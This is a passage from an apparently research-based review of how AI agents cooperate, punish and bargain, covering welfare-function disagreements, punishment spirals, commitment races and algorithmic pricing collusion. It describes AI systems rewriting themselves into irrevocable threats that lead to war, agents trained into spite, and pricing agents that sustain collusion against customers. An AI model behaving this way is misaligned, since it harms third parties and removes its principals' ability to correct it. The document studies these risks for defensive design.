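Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents have different welfare functions. Their first kind of agent was a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat whose cooperative policy could maximise any chosen welfare function. They changed its punishment from selfish play to minimising the counterpart's reward, which makes the punishment close to Clifton's minimax threat. Their second kind was *LOLA* (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which has no explicit welfare function. Each LOLA agent takes account of how its own behaviour will affect what the other learns.

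The agents played four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coins game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game above and an asymmetric version of Coins. In asymmetric Coins, both players must step on a "cooperation coin" at the same time to collect it, and one of them benefits more from it. A "disagreement coin" goes only to the player of its colour. The total reward is highest if the players always collect the cooperation coin, but a designer who also cares about equality would let the player who benefits less take a disagreement coin from time to time.

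For the tit-for-tat agents, the researchers used two ideas of fairness, the utilitarian sum and the same sum minus a penalty for inequality. They scored each pair of agents from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the two.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, agents trained apart usually cooperated as well as agents trained together. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. In asymmetric Coins, separately trained tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both used the sum and 0.95 when both used the inequality penalty. When one player used the sum and the other the penalty, they scored 0.12, but when those two players swapped functions, they scored 0.92, probably because each player's function then favored the other player more than that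 player's own function did.

Punishment contributed to the failures in asymmetric Coins. The tit-for-tat agents classed some of their counterparts' moves as defection and punished them, even though the counterparts were maximising an impartial welfare function. A fair-minded player gains by taking a disagreement coin, and the agents' switching rule checks for such gains. The harshest punishment in this game is to hold back so that neither player can collect the cooperation coin. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither player gains from a clash, so the agents didn't detect a defection. They kept choosing different schedules because they had no way to respond to an honest disagreement.

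With grim trigger, even the simple game can turn into permanent punishment. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two policies that are each optimal for a reasonable welfare function hold both players at or below their minimax values. In Bach or Stravinsky, the row agent plays B and sees the column agent deviate by playing S. If the row agent can't randomise, its harshest punishment is to keep playing B. The column agent likewise punishes by continuing to play S, so both get 0 in every round.

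These experiments show that honest disagreement can destroy cooperation, but they don't measure how often it would. The researchers designed both asymmetric games to produce such disagreements. In Bach or Stravinsky, they also discarded some tit-for-tat agents that were trained on the sum of payoffs but learned the egalitarian outcome instead.

### Checking for honest disagreement first

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a *norm-adaptive* policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat holds a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. When the counterpart does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits another function in the set. If it does, the agent draws a new function at random from the set and continues to cooperate. It punishes only defections that no function in the set explains.

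In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.91 when both players, or only the player that used the sum, accepted both functions. It rose to 0.69 when only the other player accepted both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

The designer has to list the acceptable welfare functions in advance, and a longer list gives a cheat more excuses. The row company at the depot could defend its demand for schedule B as utilitarian, whether or not it cares about the total. Stastny and colleagues also note that some disagreements aren't about welfare functions. For example, two companies could both want to charge as many vans as possible but disagree about how many will arrive tomorrow.

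### Why it pays to be stubborn

An agent that accepts several welfare functions will end up with the one its counterpart insists on. Suppose each company at the depot can deploy either a flexible agent or one that insists on its preferred schedule, and two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on B or S. Ignoring the rounds they need to settle, the average payoffs are:

| | Column agent is flexible | Column agent insists on S |
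|---|---|---|
| **Row agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row agent insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better with a stubborn agent if the other company's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. Game theorists call this kind of game *Chicken*, after two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If the companies choose without knowing each other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each deploys a stubborn agent with probability 1/3, so their agents clash permanently one time in nine.

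Stastny and colleagues show that the problem is general. Let w and v be two welfare functions, and suppose that the policies πʷ and πᵛ that maximise them are both equilibria. If agent 2 insists on v, agent 1's payoff satisfies

V₁(π₁ʷ, π₂ᵛ) ≤ V₁(π₁ᵛ, π₂ᵛ).

This follows from the definition of an equilibrium, since agent 1's half of πᵛ is a best reply to agent 2's half. If a counterpart won't change its standard, an agent can't do better than to adopt that standard. But if the counterpart knows the agent will do this, it has no reason to change. Stastny and colleagues conclude that making an agent more robust to its counterparts' norms beyond a certain point also makes it exploitable.

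An agent can reduce the reward for stubbornness by giving in only some of the time. Suppose the column agent considers the fair coin right, which would give the row agent 3, but the row agent always plays B. If the column agent plays B in slightly less than three quarters of rounds, the row agent averages slightly less than 3 and would do better to accept the coin. The column agent gets about 0.75 a round, instead of the 1 it would get by giving in completely. If the row agent sincerely believes in the utilitarian sum and never changes its mind, both agents lose about a quarter of what schedule B would have given them, though they still do better than in a permanent clash.

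Agents might also make their demands conditional on each other's. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, imagines one agent that wants 50% of a resource and another that wants 70%. If both commit to those demands, they fall back on whatever they would do without an agreement, which may be conflict. Conditional commitments would let them avoid both making rigid demands and surrendering to whoever commits first. In his simplified example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Such an agent takes everything from a flexible counterpart, so conditional commitments don't remove the advantage of being stubborn.

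### Bargaining between language models

Later experiments with language models are relevant to parts of this trade-off, but they don't repeat the test of norm-adaptive agents. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played repeated Battle of the Sexes. It kept choosing its own preferred option, even when its partner alternated between the two, and changing the payoffs made no difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people typically learn to take turns in this game. Prompting GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own improved coordination considerably.

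Newer models still struggle with the conflict of interest. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on single-round games presented as realistic high-stakes situations. In games where both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to coordinate, the models achieved the highest total payoff 80% of the time on average. In Battle of the Sexes, they did so 47% of the time, about as often as two players choosing at random. Scores in that game ranged from 23% for GPT-5 Nano to 68% for Claude 4.5 Opus. But these games are symmetric, and the same outcomes were best by the utilitarian, minimum and Nash measures in 90% of the benchmark's scenarios. The results therefore show how hard it is to choose between equally fair outcomes, but they don't show what happens when agents disagree about fairness.

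A model's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor guide to how it will bargain. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% to 71.5%. Yet when the models bargained with one another, they mostly demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, whether or not they were cooperative elsewhere.

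Some models settle for an equal split without checking whether it suits either side. This avoids an argument, but equal amounts don't bring equal benefits when agents have different needs. In the negotiations in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents needed different resources for different projects. They asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds the outcome was worse than it could have been.

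It is hard to find out which welfare function a language model follows. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, asked four models to choose between outcomes that harm several groups of people. They assumed that a model ranks outcomes by

(Σ w × sᵖ)^(1/p),

where s is the harm to a group, w is the group's weight, and p is unknown. When p is 1, only the weighted total of harm matters, as for a utilitarian. As p grows, the worst-affected group counts for more and more. The researchers chose each question on the basis of earlier answers to narrow down p, usually in ten questions or fewer. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models came out as roughly utilitarian when the search started at p = 1, but they tended to be more egalitarian when it started at the other extreme. Two companies could therefore question the same model and reach opposite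 conclusions about its standard.

A model won't necessarily follow a standard it is assigned. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two language-model agents negotiate over how to divide intensive-care beds, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent received documents that set out an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other either had no framework or was instructed to favour certain demographic groups. The agents with a framework didn't consistently optimise for it. But after three rounds of debate, the final allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. The agents with a framework also partly moderated the biased ones by contesting their proposals.

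## How punishment turns into a spiral

A *punishment spiral* is a run of punishments in which each side treats the other's punishment as a new offence. A spiral can start when agents have different ideas of fairness, or when one agent misreads a single move, even if they agree on what is fair.

### Mistakes

If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat agents misreads a C as a D, they take turns defecting from then on, just as they would after a real defection. In the example game, each gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the agents eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of C and D, and their average falls to 2.25.

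For policies with a fixed punishment, the loss depends on how harsh the punishment is and how long it lasts. Assume that each cooperative round has a 1% chance of a false alarm, that both agents see the alarm, and that they start to punish in the next round. Let δ be 0.99, V the average payoff and p the payoff per round during a permanent punishment. Then

V = (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × (0.99 × V + 0.01 × p), which gives V = (0.03 + 0.0099 × p) / 0.0199.

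If the punishment ends, the agents return to V afterwards, and a similar equation applies.

| What both agents do after a false alarm | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Attack forever | 0.0 |
| Defect forever | 2.0 |
| Attack for one round, then cooperate | 2.94 |
| Defect for two rounds, then cooperate | 2.96 |

The first false alarm comes after 100 rounds on average, and with δ = 0.99 the rounds after it carry about half the total weight. Permanent punishment therefore brings the average payoff to about halfway between the cooperative and punishment payoffs. If false alarms occur in more than about one round in 200, two agents that threaten permanent attack would both do better to defect from the start. The two short punishments reduce the average payoff very little, and either is enough to deter a counterpart this patient.

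This result depends on both agents seeing the alarm. If only one does, the one-round attack becomes two bad rounds, and the average falls from 2.94 to about 2.90. Under a less forgiving policy, the same misunderstanding could last much longer.

Grim trigger came seventh of fifteen in Axelrod's first tournament, which had no accidental errors of this kind. Some entries occasionally defected on purpose to test whether they would be punished, and grim trigger never cooperated with them again. Its ranking therefore overstates how well it would do among agents that misread each other.

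*Generous tit-for-tat*, one of two variants of tit-for-tat meant to cope with mistakes, forgives each defection with some probability g. In the example game, a very patient counterpart that defects once and then cooperates gains 2, but loses 3 if the agent retaliates. On average, it gains nothing by defecting as long as g is below 1/3. If both players use the strategy with g at 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average, whereas two ordinary tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating forever.

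*Contrite tit-for-tat* deals with an agent's own slips. If an agent defects by accident, perhaps because its software sent a booking twice, it accepts one retaliation and keeps cooperating, which ends the cycle. This works only if the agent knows it made the mistake. When one agent misreads the other's move, neither sees a mistake of its own, so they take turns retaliating as two ordinary tit-for-tat agents would. Generosity helps with both kinds of mistake. At the depot, the agents could also check the booking system's records before they punish, which would prevent some false alarms and make the rest visible to both sides.

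### Revenge

People often retaliate even when they know why they were punished. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reports the experiment closest to the three-move game. In it, 104 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in anonymous pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Some participants could only cooperate or defect. Others could also punish, which used up their move for that round and took 1 point from them and 4 from their partner. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave their partner 2 points in one version and 3 in the other.

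| Partner's benefit from cooperation | Cooperation without the punishing move | Cooperation with it | Share of moves that were punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 points | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

The punishing move led to more cooperation, but average payoffs didn't change significantly. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished anyone, and in both versions the lowest earners tended to punish most. In one game, a player answered a defection with three punishments in a row, and the partner eventually replied with four. After six rounds, they had lost 20 and 14 points, while steady cooperation would have earned them 6 each. In another game, one player punished a partner who had always cooperated, and both then defected.

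Dreber and colleagues found that players' responses to a defection also predicted their earnings, which suggests that punishers didn't earn less only because they met more defectors. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish. However, the threat of permanent defection could sustain cooperation in both versions of the game, because the chance of another round was 75% and the minimum chances required were 2/3 and 1/2. The players didn't need a harsher threat, so the experiment is weak evidence about situations in which only an attack would deter defection.

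Most other experiments use a *public goods game*. Each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common project, which benefits everybody equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by contributing nothing. In the versions with punishment, members then see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

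In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran this game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which a player could pay one token to remove three from another player. In Boston, average contributions were 9.3 of 20 tokens without punishment and 18 with it. In Athens, they were 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

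*Antisocial punishment*, meaning punishment of people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied most between cities. In some cities it was rare, while in others people punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge is a likely motive, because people who had been punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. An agent that retaliates without knowing who harmed it could make the same mistake and attack the counterparts most willing to cooperate.

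Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, gave people who had been punished a chance to punish back. In groups that changed every round, they retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. More than half of the retaliations were equally severe, and 13% were more severe. Average contributions rose from 4.0 to 6.8 tokens in one session and from 3.2 to 5.8 in another, but fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in the third, compared with what the same participants contributed without punishment. In the earlier experiment he built on, where nobody could retaliate, punishment had raised contributions from 3.7 to 11.5. In the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikiforakis concludes that the threat of retaliation makes cooperators less willing to punish, so cooperation breaks down and groups earn less than they would without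 punishment.

These experiments were short, and punishment may take time to become beneficial. Gächter, Renner and Sefton therefore compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, as described in the University of Nottingham's *The benefits of punishment* (2008). In groups of three, punishment was moderately harmful over 10 rounds and highly beneficial over 50. In the long games, the possibility of punishment was enough to make most people contribute, so participants rarely had to punish, as deterrence theory predicts. However, they had only one opportunity to punish in each round and punished anonymously, which made revenge difficult.

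*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether the long-run benefit survives when people can take revenge. The experiment assigned 120 students to 30 groups of four, which played for 30 rounds. In a third of the groups, members couldn't punish. In another third, they could punish once per round, and their identities changed every round. In the remaining groups, members kept their identities, saw who had punished whom, and could keep punishing within a round for as long as they wanted to and could afford it.

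| | No punishment | Punishment without revenge | Punishment with revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 5.2 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| Punishment points, rounds 1–15 | – | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Punishment points, rounds 16–30 | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |

When revenge was impossible, punishment became rare and earnings rose, as in the longer experiment. When people could take revenge, contributions were almost as high, but people kept punishing and didn't earn significantly more than those in groups that couldn't punish. Most of the continued punishment came from two of the ten groups, whose members were feuding. With so few groups, the difference in earnings between punishment with and without possible revenge wasn't statistically significant either. The results suggest that allowing revenge seriously harms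 a few groups but leaves many unharmed.

Much of this retaliation seems to be emotional. Bayer (2019) found in a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment that people retaliated whether or not punishing them had been in the punisher's interest. Threats that a selfish punisher would have no reason to carry out deterred people as well as credible ones did. An agent dealing with people therefore can't count on them to accept a punishment because it was justified, or to ignore a threat because carrying it out would be irrational.

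Software can retaliate without emotion. Ordinary tit-for-tat responds to a deserved punishment exactly as it does to an unprovoked defection. Clifton and Riché's agents used a signal to mark punishment as punishment, and Abreu's penal codes solve the same problem by specifying in advance what each side must do. Talking also seems to help people. In the experiments in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, participants contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate.

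Another remedy is to let somebody else do the punishing. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage from antisocial punishment as one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models a simple version in which players pay into a punishment fund before the game begins. If the fund also punishes players who don't contribute, it displaces individual punishers and cooperation is very stable. But average income is lower, because players have to maintain the fund even when nobody cheats. The model doesn't include revenge, so it shows only that such a fund can sustain itself. At the depot, the owner could hold a deposit from each company and deduct fines from it, so neither agent would have to jam the other's bookings.

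### Punishment that drives out cooperators

Punishment can destroy cooperation even if nobody retaliates, because it lowers the payoffs of the cooperators who carry it out. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, simulated 10,000 learning agents on a grid. Each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and learned from its own rewards. Only cooperators could punish, and each round they each had a 20% chance of punishing all the defectors next to them.

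Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When each act of punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.4, a fine of 0.62 reduced cooperation almost to zero, while a fine of 0.63 led to a high level of cooperation. An agent gained only 0.1 by defecting on a cooperator, so even the smaller fine was several times the gain. But agents could avoid the loss from punishing others by not cooperating, and below the threshold they learned to do that.

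Near such thresholds, chance can decide the outcome. Zhao and colleagues ran the simulation twice with identical settings. Small clusters of cooperators survived the early losses and spread across the grid in one run, but died out in the other. The outcome also depended on history. When they gradually raised the cost of punishing until cooperation collapsed and then lowered it again, cooperation didn't return at the cost where it had collapsed.

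These agents punish at random rather than by choice, so the exact thresholds have little bearing on two agents with a built-in switching rule. But if the agents keep learning after deployment, a mild punishment that greatly lowers the punisher's own payoff can be worse than none. The designers could reduce the punisher's loss, for instance by using fines that the depot owner collects, or start the agents with an established habit of cooperation.

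The damage can also carry over from one round to the next. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters who punish a companion for holding back in a battle. Both the punishers and their target have less energy for the next day's hunt, so they catch less, eat less and become weaker still. In the example game, cooperation still yields 3 each after any number of attacks. If an attack on the depot could break a charger, the calculations for short punishments would be too optimistic, because cooperation would be worth less afterwards.

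### Races to commit

In the cases so far, agents start punishing after they have interacted, but they can also commit to punishing before they meet. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to threats that are already credible. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore gains by committing before the other does, even though both would benefit from learning more first.

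If both agents commit without knowing what the other has done, their commitments can be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullying heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later, they meet and fight an all-out war that neither can call off.

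The difference between the two standards can be small. In the earlier example where the row company has another charger worth 1 a day, the Nash solution gives the row company 3.5 a day and the column company 1.25, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives them 3.14 and 1.43. If the row agent has committed to the first and the column agent to the second, they disagree over 0.36 a day for the row company. A permanent clash would leave the row company with 1 a day and the column company with nothing.

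One objection is that capable agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be first makes them commit while they still know little, when they might be less wise than they later become. Another objection is that devastating threats are rare among people. He answers that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas a program can by changing its code. He also expects some AI systems to be harder to retaliate against than people, which would make threats less risky for them. His argument is about incentives and has no experiments behind it, and he isn't certain that the problem is big.

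A compulsory delay for both agents, of the kind *Boomerang* proposes, would help by letting each see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But an agent that had secretly bound itself beforehand could exploit one that waited, so both principals would need to be able to verify that neither agent had already bound itself.

Conditional commitments let an agent bind itself early and still respond to what it learns. It might commit to demanding its preferred division, but to giving in only some of the time if the counterpart has made an incompatible commitment. If the column agent at the depot refused the row agent's demand one day in seven, the row company would average 3.14, which is what the column agent considers fair. The column company would average 1.07, and the disagreement would ruin one day a week instead of all seven.

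Keeping small disagreements small may be more realistic than preventing them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, originally proposed a full solution for superintelligent systems, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that, if two agents' commitments overlap slightly, the proposal can stop the overlap from escalating to disaster.

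A third response is to ignore threats, although this too works only if the counterpart learns of the policy before committing itself. An agent that ignores every threat can't be deterred from defecting, so nobody could enforce an agreement against it. It therefore needs a standard for distinguishing legitimate deterrence from extortion, and Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because they had different standards.

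### Agents that come to prefer harm

Training agents to punish might give them a lasting preference for harming others. The punishment network in Clifton and Riché's agents learns to do harm for its own sake, but it acts only after the agent detects a defection. If a designer trained a single network both to cooperate and to punish, the harmful behaviour might carry over to situations where nobody had defected.

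Training could also favour spite because spite makes threats credible. Suppose an agent values each outcome at its own payoff minus *a* times the other agent's payoff. Against a defector in the example game, attacking is worth −1 + 2*a* to it, and defecting is worth 1 − *a*. If *a* is above 2/3, the agent prefers to attack, so its threat of permanent attack is credible. If credible threats earn agents better treatment, training that selects for high rewards may also select for spite.

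The same preference makes cooperation harder. When a is above 2/3 for both agents, mutual attack is the only equilibrium of a single round. They can still cooperate in a repeated game if they are patient, but when a is 0.7, the threat of permanent attack works only if δ is at least 0.69, compared with 0.29 for ordinary agents. When a reaches 1, mutual cooperation is worth no more to them than mutual attack, so no threat can sustain it.

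Some evidence suggests that people have such preferences. In the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, participants paid to punish even in the last round, when punishment could no longer influence anyone, and Sefton took this to suggest an emotional motive. According to *Explaining antisocial punishment*, the discovery that people punish cooperators led some researchers to reconsider the human tendency towards spite and extreme competitiveness. These preferences may have many origins, so this evidence doesn't show that practice in punishing creates them.

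The evidence is weaker for trained agents. Schmid and colleagues rewarded agents for punishing, and some of these agents went on to penalise cooperators. But the punishers received the fines, so profit alone could explain this. Clifton asked in 2020 whether training agents together would teach them to punish unfair behaviour even when this lowers their own payoff, as people do. Even if it did, that wouldn't establish a preference for harm, because an agent may punish only to encourage later cooperation.

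A test for spite would let an agent give up some of its own payoff to harm a counterpart it will never meet again. An agent trained only in long games might still punish a defector in this test out of habit, so a better sign of spite is whether it also harms cooperators and strangers, and how much payoff it will give up to do so. Designers can reduce the risk of spite by using selfish play as the punishment, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did, because selfish play never rewards an agent for another's loss. If they need a policy that minimises the counterpart's payoff, they can train it separately and leave it out of any later training.

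### Warning signs in logs of play

Cooperation rates alone can hide a spiral, as the feuding groups in Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment show. Anyone reviewing two agents' logs should also check the order of the moves and what each agent's switching rule recorded.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agents take turns defecting | One misread move, repeated by tit-for-tat |
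| One agent records a defection where the other records cooperation | A false alarm or different ideas of fairness |
| Punishments follow punishments, with no other offence in between | Retaliation, or a missing signal that marks punishment as punishment |
| Each punishment is longer or harsher than the last | Escalation, perhaps from a rule that raises the penalty after every offence |
| An agent cooperates less after it has paid to punish | Punishment that costs the punisher too much |
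| An agent makes the same demand whatever the counterpart does | An incompatible commitment |
| An agent harms cooperators, or pays to do harm when no rounds remain | Spite, or a punishing habit carried over from training |

None of these patterns proves what caused it. For example, repeated punishment may be the correct response to a counterpart that keeps cheating. To test whether a misreading started the spiral, the reviewer can restart the agents from the round before the first punishment, correct the suspected misreading and see whether they go back to cooperating.

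Averages across many pairs can also mislead, since a few feuds can account for most of the damage. Reviewers should therefore look at the worst pairs separately, and at how the amount of punishment changes over time. An early fall in cooperation is hard to interpret. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, cooperation fell at first both in the runs that later recovered and in those that collapsed. Where an attack can do lasting damage, waiting to see whether cooperation recovers is too risky, so the principals should agree before deployment on how many consecutive punishments will suspend both agents and bring in a person.

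## Testing whether trained agents really deter: pricing algorithms

Researchers can tell from logs that an agent retaliates, but not whether its retaliation makes cheating a bad choice. They have studied this question most closely in simulated markets, where agents that set prices seemed to learn to punish each other without being programmed to. These agents cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. A principal that wants its agent to deter cheating needs the same tests as a regulator that wants to break up a cartel.

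### A price war nobody programmed

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products that each chose one of 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, every round. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. If the sellers could choose only between those two prices, they would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, each would earn 0.34 a round if both charged the high price and 0.22 if both charged the low one. If one undercut the other, it would earn 0.37 and the other would earn 0.12.

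Each seller used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent remembers only the two prices of the last round, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each of them, it keeps an estimate, Q, of the discounted profit that each of the 15 prices will lead to. After every round, it corrects the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

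Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The agents picked prices at random at first, then did so less and less often, otherwise charging the price with the highest Q. Training ended once neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took between about 400,000 and several million rounds.

In the main experiment, the trained sellers earned about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that rest on reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues didn't treat the result as proof of collusion, because earlier simulations had produced high prices even among agents without memory, which can't punish.

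To test whether trained agents punish undercutting, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut the other for a single round, then let both play as they had learned. The rival typically cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next round. Both agents then raised their prices again, and the price war usually ended after five to seven rounds. Undercutting lowered the deviating agent's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and failed to raise them in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish defection and then return to cooperation.

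Two other results supported that reading. The agents colluded less when they put less weight on future profits, as deterrence theory predicts. At a δ of 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the cartel's to 16%. And after a small price cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them, which would not be expected of a system that simply drifts back to its resting point.

### Testing the frozen agents

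Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, then switched learning off before testing so that the agents could act only on the policies they had already learned. The pairs charged about 1.78 on average, roughly 20% above the competitive price. When one agent was forced to undercut the other, the rival's price fell, as expected, in 1,013 pairs, and both agents returned to their earlier prices in 1,006.

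The researchers then forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level for a round. A higher price sends customers to the rival, so a rival that punished only undercutting would not retaliate. Yet the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed price wars after price rises. They also found that agents can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from them.

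This test rules out a response aimed specifically at cheating, but not punishment in general, because a penal code can prescribe the same response to every departure from the agreed path. A rival that reacts to price rises as well as price cuts may still make undercutting unprofitable.

The return to high prices is weak evidence that the agents decided to cooperate again. Once two agents with one round of memory stop learning and exploring, the current prices fully determine the next ones, so play must eventually settle on fixed prices or a repeating cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced play from all 225 starting points. In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same prices or the same cycle, so those pairs would have returned to them after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the agents reliably restart cooperation.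 Their map of one session shows prices first moving towards low levels from almost anywhere and then climbing. If most pairs behave like this, a small price cut will lead to deeper cuts whether or not the agents are punishing anything.

As a control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the agents' tables with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials and took 14 rounds to do so, compared with 99% and five rounds for trained pairs. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but the agents would often have returned without it.

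The agents didn't learn a clear rule for punishing, although a table with 225 situations is large enough to hold one. The researchers confirmed this by writing two working tables of the same size by hand. One agent punished for as long as its rival undercut it, and the other punished forever.

Each trained agent also played against a grim-trigger seller that began by cooperating. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four rounds and set off permanent punishment. The cooperative start matters because, from random prices, the grim-trigger seller would usually have started punishing at once, and the agents would have had no cooperation to lose. The result suggests that the agents hadn't learned in general that undercutting brings punishment. It is weaker evidence about whether they deter others, since it tests how they respond to a threat and not how they make one.

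### Unfamiliar partners

Next, the researchers paired agents from different training runs. The collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and 7% of the new pairs charged less than the competitive price. Each agent had learned to cooperate only with the partner it trained with.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether the collapse came from a disagreement about which price to defend, like the one between agents with different welfare functions. They paired agents that had settled on the same price in training, and the index was still only 0.14, so a disagreement about the price doesn't explain the collapse.

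Calvano and colleagues also paired agents that had not trained together and let them keep learning. The extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the cartel's, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. A regulator who broke up pairs of pricing agents would therefore lower prices only until the new pairs learned to coordinate. If the two companies at the charging depot used agents of this kind, cooperation might end whenever either company replaced its software.

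### The best way to cheat

The tests so far examine what the response looks like, but whether it deters depends on what a cheater can earn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original calculation, in which the cheater undercuts for one round and then returns to its learned policy. On average, the cheater gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterwards. Undercutting was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to the original result.

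They then looked for the best deviation of any kind. With one agent frozen, its partner faces a planning problem with 225 situations, which dynamic programming solves exactly. The best plan raised the partner's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by up to 94%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already using a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. The other 1,023 pairs were therefore not in a Nash equilibrium.

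A version of the example game shows how both results can hold. Suppose an agent answers a defection with one round of D and then returns to C, whatever happens in that round. With a δ of 0.95, a counterpart that defects once and goes back to cooperating gains 2 and then loses 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, so it ends up worse off. But a counterpart that defects in every round alternates between 5 and 1, a discounted average of 3.05 a round, which is slightly more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Someone who tested only the single defection would wrongly conclude that the punishment deters defection.

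The agents in the market never found their better plans because they explored less and less as training went on and, by the end, had little experience of anything except their usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion survives "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay".

The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts, unlike those of Calvano and colleagues. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best deviation gained 10.4%. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions had reached a Nash equilibrium at the prices the agents charged, and that agents gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure measures the gain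 from changing one move at a time, while theirs measures the gain from a whole new plan. That would reconcile the two results, but Calvano and colleagues say they compared their agents' play with the best response to the rival. Training more pairs under the original rule would help establish how large the gain is.

### Evidence that some agents do punish

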